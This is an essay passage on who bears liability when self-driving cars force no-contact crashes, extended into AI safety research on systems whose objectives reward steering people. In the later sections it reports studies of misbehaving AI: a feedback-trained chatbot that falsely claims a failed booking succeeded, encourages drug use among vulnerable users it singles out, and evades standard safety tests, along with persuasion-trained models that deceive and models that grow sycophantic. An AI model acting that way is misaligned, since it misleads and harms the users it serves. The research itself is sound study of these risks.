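Companies sometimes report crashes that their cars seem to have avoided. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report from Avride, which operates self-driving cars with a human supervisor on board. In May 2026, one of its cars was moving left at 7 mph (11 km/h) after a traffic light in Dallas while the car behind tried to overtake it on the left. Avride described its vehicle as "adjacent to a collision", which fits a no-contact crash well but doesn't show who should have yielded.

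### What the planner's log could prove

A human driver who cut in can say he expected the driver behind to have plenty of room, but an automated car may have recorded what its planner predicted. For example, the log of the slip-road merge might contain a forecast that the hatchback will slow from 100 km/h to 80, with a 95% probability that its driver makes room.

The forecast would help her show causation. If the company argued that she swerved for no reason, she could reply that its own software had predicted the merge would force her to react. Replaying the merge with a driver who never reacts, as in the earlier test for intent, could strengthen her case.

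It is harder to say whether the forecast counts as foresight. In negligence law, foreseeability normally depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, so it hardly matters that no employee saw the number. It also doesn't help the company much that the model predicted braking and she swerved, because courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and the precise sequence matters less. The House of Lords took this approach in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which a boy suffered burns from a paraffin lamp in a way nobody would have expected. A crash is a foreseeable result of pulling in 20 metres ahead of someone at 100 km/h, whether or not the car has a response model.

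The log could be more damaging for what it reveals about the company's priorities. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that failing to take a precaution is negligent when the burden of taking it is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Here the precaution is to wait, which costs the car G. With p as the probability that she yields and L as everybody's loss from a failed merge, merging is negligent by Hand's test if

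G < (1 − p) × L

The planner in the merge example uses nearly the same rule, with C, its penalty for a failed merge, in place of L. The two rules agree when C includes everyone's losses. Suppose C is 50 because it leaves out her injuries, and including them would make L 100. With p at 0.95 and G at 4, the planner calculates an average loss of 2.5 and merges. The average loss to everyone is 5, which is more than G, so by Hand's test it should have waited. Her lawyer could make this argument using only the company's numbers.

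The company would answer that engineers adjusted these numbers until the car drove well and never meant them to measure injuries. That is a fair point about any single penalty, but it is less convincing if the cost function has no term for harm outside the car. Juries also seldom do this calculation, since judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done.

A company also can't defend itself by pointing to a confident forecast. If the log shows a 99% chance of yielding but drivers in that situation yield 80% of the time, the company has to explain why it relied on such a poor model. Comparing past forecasts with what drivers did would have exposed the error. A company that made the comparison and ignored the result is in a worse position than one that never checked, especially on punitive damages. Section 3294 of California's Civil Code generally requires proof of malice,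 fraud or oppression for these damages, and malice can include conscious disregard for other people's safety. For a corporation, the law looks at the state of mind of an officer, director or managing agent. These people don't read individual forecasts, but one of them may well have read a summary of how often the forecasts were wrong.

This could tempt companies to keep fewer records. Software that learns to drive from video may not produce a separate forecast of the driver's reaction at all. In Germany and France, the driver doesn't have to prove carelessness, so the forecast matters less than plain evidence that the car moved across and when.

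### Whether the log survives

The California DMV rules require a recorder that saves sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. But the rules describe a collision between the automated vehicle and another vehicle, person or object, which, read literally, excludes the hatchback's impact with the barrier. They also don't expressly mention storing predictions. After a reported crash, the department may ask for more, including the braking and steering commands the software issued, but it can obtain only what the company still has.

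Germany's Road Traffic Act deals with this better. Section 1g requires the keeper of a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to store specified data in conflict situations, including accidents and near-accidents, and during unplanned lane changes and swerves. Those terms clearly cover a no-contact crash, if the car detects that one has happened.

European claimants will also find it easier to obtain the data. A new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective, but the manufacturer can try to rebut this.

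In Britain, much of this dispute would be between companies. In *Robotaxi hooligans*, an insurance trade article, Sellers expects injured people to claim from the motor insurer first, even when they suspect a software fault. The insurer would then need authenticated data and a record of the code running at the time to recover its money. Sellers adds that claims handlers will need technical help to tell an acceptably assertive manoeuvre from a breach of the duty of care.

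### Recalls and lawsuits so far

The American regulator NHTSA has already treated merging without yielding as a possible defect. It opened an investigation of Avride in May 2026 after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Videos showed Avride's cars changing lanes into other vehicles or into their paths, among other failures. The agency thought these failures might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness" as well as a lack of competence.

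Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles in August. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) describes the defect as moving into an adjacent lane without properly yielding or keeping a safe margin. It lists "near-contact" with other road users among the risks, so a merge can be part of a safety defect even if the cars never touch. The stated cause is that the software could make inaccurate sideways movements "with high confidence". This might mean that it mispredicted what other drivers would do, but it could equally mean that it misjudged where they were.

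Avride had fixed the problem in updates between January and March that restricted sideways movements and blocked lane changes when the software detected a potential conflict. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, someone hurt before the updates generally couldn't use them to prove negligence or a defect. But the company's earlier near-miss records, which it reviewed for the investigation, could show what it knew at the time.

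Court rulings on no-contact crashes involving automated cars are much harder to find. Motor claims usually settle, so the number of such disputes is unknown. One early lawsuit was similar, although the vehicles did touch. The motorcyclist Oscar Nilsson sued General Motors in 2018 after one of its self-driving cars began a lane change in San Francisco, then returned to its original lane as he was moving up beside it. They collided and he fell. The company blamed him for moving over before it was safe. They settled, so no court decided whether abandoning the lane change had been careless.

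A later case shows how much the data can matter. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. The plaintiffs' experts had recovered data from the car's computer that Tesla had said it didn't have. That effort made sense in a case worth many millions of dollars, but a driver with a scraped door and a sore neck could spend more on an expert to read the planner's log than she would get in compensation. In France, she might need only a dashcam video showing the car move in ahead of her.

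## What the case shows about AI systems that steer people

A planner's log can show that a car predicted a driver would brake. AI safety researchers ask more generally whether a system's objective gives it an incentive to change what people do. They ask this more often about recommendation feeds and chatbots than about cars, and one of their tools, the causal influence diagram, doesn't require a log.

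### The merge as a diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a situation as points joined by arrows. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses separate points for the system's decision, the utility it tries to maximise, and anything else that matters. An arrow from one point to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into the decision shows what information the system has when it decides.

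In the slip-road merge, the most important arrows are

car's decision → driver's braking → car's reward

Another arrow runs directly from the decision to the reward, because moving in gets the car off the slip road whatever the driver does. The path through her braking, not the direct one, creates an instrumental control incentive, a reason built into the objective to change something because the change helps to meet that objective. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive over something exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to the reward.

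Whether the car has an incentive to influence the driver depends on the probabilities and payoffs. Under the formal definition, the incentive exists if the car's utility would change when its best decision stays fixed but the driver behaves as she would have under another decision. Suppose she yields with probability 0.95, so the car's best choice is to merge, for an average gain of 1.5. If the car still merged but she held her speed, as she would have if it had hung back, it would gain 4 and lose 50, for a net of −46, so merging is worthwhile only because of its effect on her.

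A reactive planner also affects the cautious driver, but its model doesn't represent her braking as an effect of its decision, so it has no incentive to make her brake.

The car has no control incentive over her driver type, because merging once can't make her timid. But her type affects the gap she leaves, which the car observes. The car therefore has what Everitt and colleagues call a response incentive, which exists when every best policy reacts to some variable, even one the system never observes. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school. Race affects which school people attend, so the best predictor treats some applicants differently because of race. Leaving the school out of the data removes the incentive. A merging car has no such easy fix, because it has to observe the gap to fit into it, and the gap reveals the driver's caution.

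The diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is, and drawing one requires knowing what causes what. That is easy enough for a merge but harder for a news feed, where it isn't even clear how to separate a person's beliefs from her preferences. Carroll, Chan and colleagues, whose four axes of manipulation include incentives, use a simple version of the feed. At each step it chooses posts to suit the user's current state and earns a reward, such as a click. Those posts also change the user's later states, which affect later rewards. A feed that maximises the total reward therefore has an incentive to turn its users into people who click more. As in the merge, the system's action affects its reward through the person, but here it changes her future interests and moods instead of whether she brakes.

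### Systems that learn to change their users

A recommendation system can predict clicks better by learning more about its users or by making them more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that designers often assume the system won't do the second. An incentive to change users can exist even when the system's learning method can't discover it. A new training method can then reveal that incentive, even if the objective stays the same.

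Their simplest demonstration has a program repeatedly guess two random numbers that average zero, so zero is the best guess for both. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the program less accurate now but makes the other number less variable, and so easier to guess, next time. With ordinary training, programs learned to guess zero. The researchers then added an outer loop that regularly replaced the worst-scoring programs with copies of the best, and many programs learned to guess above 0.5 for the later benefit. In a simulated news feed, the same outer loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. A car company that tries many versions of its software and keeps the one with the shortest journeys is running a similar outer loop. The researchers built the simulated users to grow to like whatever they saw, so the experiment shows that training can exploit this tendency but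 not how strong it is in people.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider systems that change what a person wants. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is positive from the third step onwards, so the system has a reason to convert him. Bob wanted never to see this material before he was converted, but always wants to see it afterwards, and the mathematics does not determine which of these preferences the system should serve.

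The closest counterpart to the planner that picks out cautious drivers is a chatbot described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Williams, Carroll and colleagues took a language model with ordinary safety training and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot learned to tell users that a ticket had been booked when the booking tool had failed. In another, users confided in it as they would in a therapist, some about wanting to take drugs. Even when only 2% of these users would reward encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to give nearly everyone else sound advice. It identified them from details of their background, even when those details didn't describe them as gullible.

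This chatbot scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show how often this happens in practice. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users who reward harmful replies is enough to cause it, and that claim is hard to dispute.

Later work has mostly made the worry more concrete. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained language models to win sales, votes or attention from simulated audiences, and found that small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception and disinformation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on human preferences increases flattery if flattering answers are over-represented among the original model's highest-scoring answers. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve users' long-term well-being, notes that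 OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) extends the research from deception to coercive persuasion, which is probably the closest chatbot equivalent of a forced merge.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real chatbot conversations and found people who had adopted distorted beliefs that the AI had validated, then acted on them by ending relationships, moving away or confronting supposed conspirators. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret. The study could detect such cases only when people mentioned them in the same conversation, and it doesn't show that training on user ratings was the cause.

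### How close the parallel is

A driver can see the car that cuts in front of her, but someone talking to a chatbot may not notice its tactics. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an AI agent tried to move people's opinions on a 100-point scale. Opinions shifted by 15.3 points on average, but by only 3.3 when people saw on-screen warnings about the manipulative tactics as they occurred. Warning the hatchback driver that the car is counting on her to brake would not help her, since she has to brake anyway. A warning would help her against a feint, which works only if she believes it.

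The two cases also differ in how long the influence lasts. A merge takes seconds, while a feed can influence the same person for years. The difference shrinks if the car's software learns from its own journeys. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a temporary boost to some videos can have lasting effects, because the system learns from users' responses to the boosted videos. A month of pushy driving could likewise fill a company's records with drivers who gave way, and the next version of the software would predict more yielding. Sagheb and colleagues deliberately narrow the difference with a long-term planner that models how a driver's strategy changes from one encounter to the next. They treat the 2024 model of changeable preferences as a special case of their own framework.

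A single merge changes what the driver does but not what she prefers. She wanted to stay at 100 km/h before the car moved in and would say the same afterwards, so she is worse off by her own standard. In Bob's case, it is unclear whose standard applies. Repeated encounters make it harder to tell whether a driver's preferences have changed. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that when people keep choosing the same content, this may reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure or both. Similarly, someone who always waves robotaxis through may enjoy being helpful, or may have learned that robotaxis push in.

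Driving is in one respect a harder case than chatbots, because a pushy car affects people outside it, who cannot correct software that learns from its passengers. Chatbots mostly affect their users, though the partners and alleged conspirators in *Who's in Charge?* were affected too.

Cars and chatbots can steer people by design or because of what they learned in training. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) sets out to shape drivers' intentions, and reports doing so at a simulated junction without compromising safety. Its engineers put the effect on drivers into the model and could remove it. The chatbot learned to look for gullible users without being told to, and it has no module for this that engineers could delete. Driving software that learns from video is more like the chatbot in this respect.

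The parallel is closest when the system targets the people who are easiest to influence. If a chatbot gives harmful advice to 2% of its users, 98% of randomly chosen conversations look fine. A car that pushes in only ahead of timid drivers could likewise look fine on a test track where the other drivers are professionals. Williams and colleagues add that paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about them and can learn only tactics that work on raters in general. A planner that can't tell drivers apart is similarly limited to tactics that work on drivers in general.

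### What the proposed remedies would do to the merge

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a feed for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user as she was before the feed influenced her, so that changing her opinions doesn't increase the feed's reward. Applied to the merge, this means scoring each option against a driver whom the car can't affect. The car's software then becomes a reactive planner again, so the car waits.

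Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose blocking only some of the diagram's paths. Designers mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. The system then scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would under a default action.

In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent shoves the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent scores the short way as blocked even after a shove, so it has nothing to gain by shoving and goes the long way round. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

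For the merge, designers could mark the driver's braking as delicate. If the default action is to hang back, the car behaves much like a reactive planner, waiting unless she opens a gap for reasons of her own. Where two lanes become one, the default could instead be to merge in turn, as a considerate driver would. If 99% of drivers make room for a car merging in turn, going first is worth 4 − 0.01 × 50 = 3.5, so the car goes.

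An AI system can influence people even when it has no incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues warn that their method for removing the incentive is safe only if whatever the system shouldn't try to influence is stable, meaning that accidental influence rarely does harm. In their simulated news feed, the method slowed the drift in users' interests, but some drift remained even when the posts were random. Drivers aren't stable in this sense, because a car that crosses a lane line through poor steering can make someone swerve, even if the swerve doesn't benefit the car.

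The driver's beliefs about the car may also be a better thing to mark as delicate than her braking. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a simple penalty would stop the shoving in their example, and designers can penalise braking too, as Sun and colleagues did with their courtesy term. Beliefs are harder to penalise. Designers could therefore let the planner rely on her braking, but score each manoeuvre as if she knew the car's real plan. An open merge would score as well as before, but a brief acceleration meant to make her wait would become pointless, because a driver who knew that the car was about to slow down again would turn anyway.

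The 2016 planner assumes that the human driver knows its plan, so it gains nothing by feinting, but it relies too much on her yielding. A safer design would forecast her response twice, once assuming she knows only what she realistically can and once assuming she knows the plan, and carry out only manoeuvres that score well in both forecasts.

Some remedies stop a system from benefiting later from what it does now. *MONA* (2025) uses Everitt and colleagues' criterion to prove that its training method leaves an agent with a control incentive over the current step but none over later ones. If each encounter counts as a step, a car trained this way would have no incentive to wear drivers down over several weeks, but it would still merge ahead of the hatchback. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learning programs between copies of their environment, so that none could benefit from changes it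 had caused. This worked in their simple tests but failed in the simulated news feed. A company could similarly rotate software versions between cities, but the car would still gain immediately from the merge.

Planning only a short way ahead can even make a system push people harder. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets clicks now but makes users trust the feed less later. Similarly, a planner that plans only for the current merge ignores the risk of teaching drivers to stop yielding. A planner that looks further ahead might push less to avoid this, or it might find ways to keep its influence, such as keeping people unsure.

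Another approach is to limit influence directly. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a cap on how far a system may shift a person's preferences in one step and a budget for the total shift over time. The UN's limit on how hard a car may make others brake resembles the cap, but it doesn't restrict the total braking over time, so a fleet could make the same commuter brake gently twice a day for years.

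Any such limit needs a baseline to measure influence against. Carroll, Foote and colleagues use what would have happened if the system had done nothing. For a feed, that could mean random posts, posts in date order or no feed at all. A car doing 100 km/h towards the end of a slip road cannot do nothing, but its designers can at least use the priority rules as a baseline.

A penalty on all influence would also discourage useful influence. Krueger and colleagues mention an alarm that warns drivers of an imminent collision, which is valuable because it changes what they do. The 2024 paper compares eight objectives for systems that can change people's preferences, and finds that each either permits bad influence or is too cautious to be practical. The strictest allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction. If inaction means hanging back, the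 car could not merge ahead of anyone who would even slightly prefer not to slow down.

Filtering the training data is less drastic, but it can replace one harmful behaviour with another. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations, their booking chatbot stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of the trip. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. A company that deleted every clip of hard braking from its driving data might similarly end up with cars that edge towards a lane until people hang back. It should therefore also measure how much time and room other drivers lose.

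### Whether traffic is too different

Sceptics could object that driving is a poor guide to feeds and chatbots, because traffic is mutual, open and governed by rules. People on the road resist being steered, and some take advantage of cautious cars. Everyone can see the cars move. The Highway Code sets out who should give way, but no similar code limits how much of someone's evening a video feed may take.

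The point about mutuality is the least convincing, because feed users push back too. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting, and cites surveys in which users report choosing content strategically. Traffic is also less open than it looks, because the hatchback driver sees the car move in but not the estimate of her character that may have led it to choose her gap.

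A bigger difference is that driving has right-of-way rules. These can settle who should go first even though every car on the road influences the others, so blocking all influence is a clumsy way to prevent what a duty to give way already forbids. A chatbot that comforts a lonely user has no comparable rules, which gives its designers more reason to accept a blunt remedy. A courtesy term that works well on a slip road is therefore weak evidence that a similar penalty would work in a chatbot.

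The test of replaying a merge with the driver reclassified from cautious to bold doesn't depend on traffic rules, and it can be applied almost unchanged to other AI systems that steer people. Williams and colleagues ran a similar test on their chatbot. They gave it two users who differed only in their character traits, and it answered them differently.
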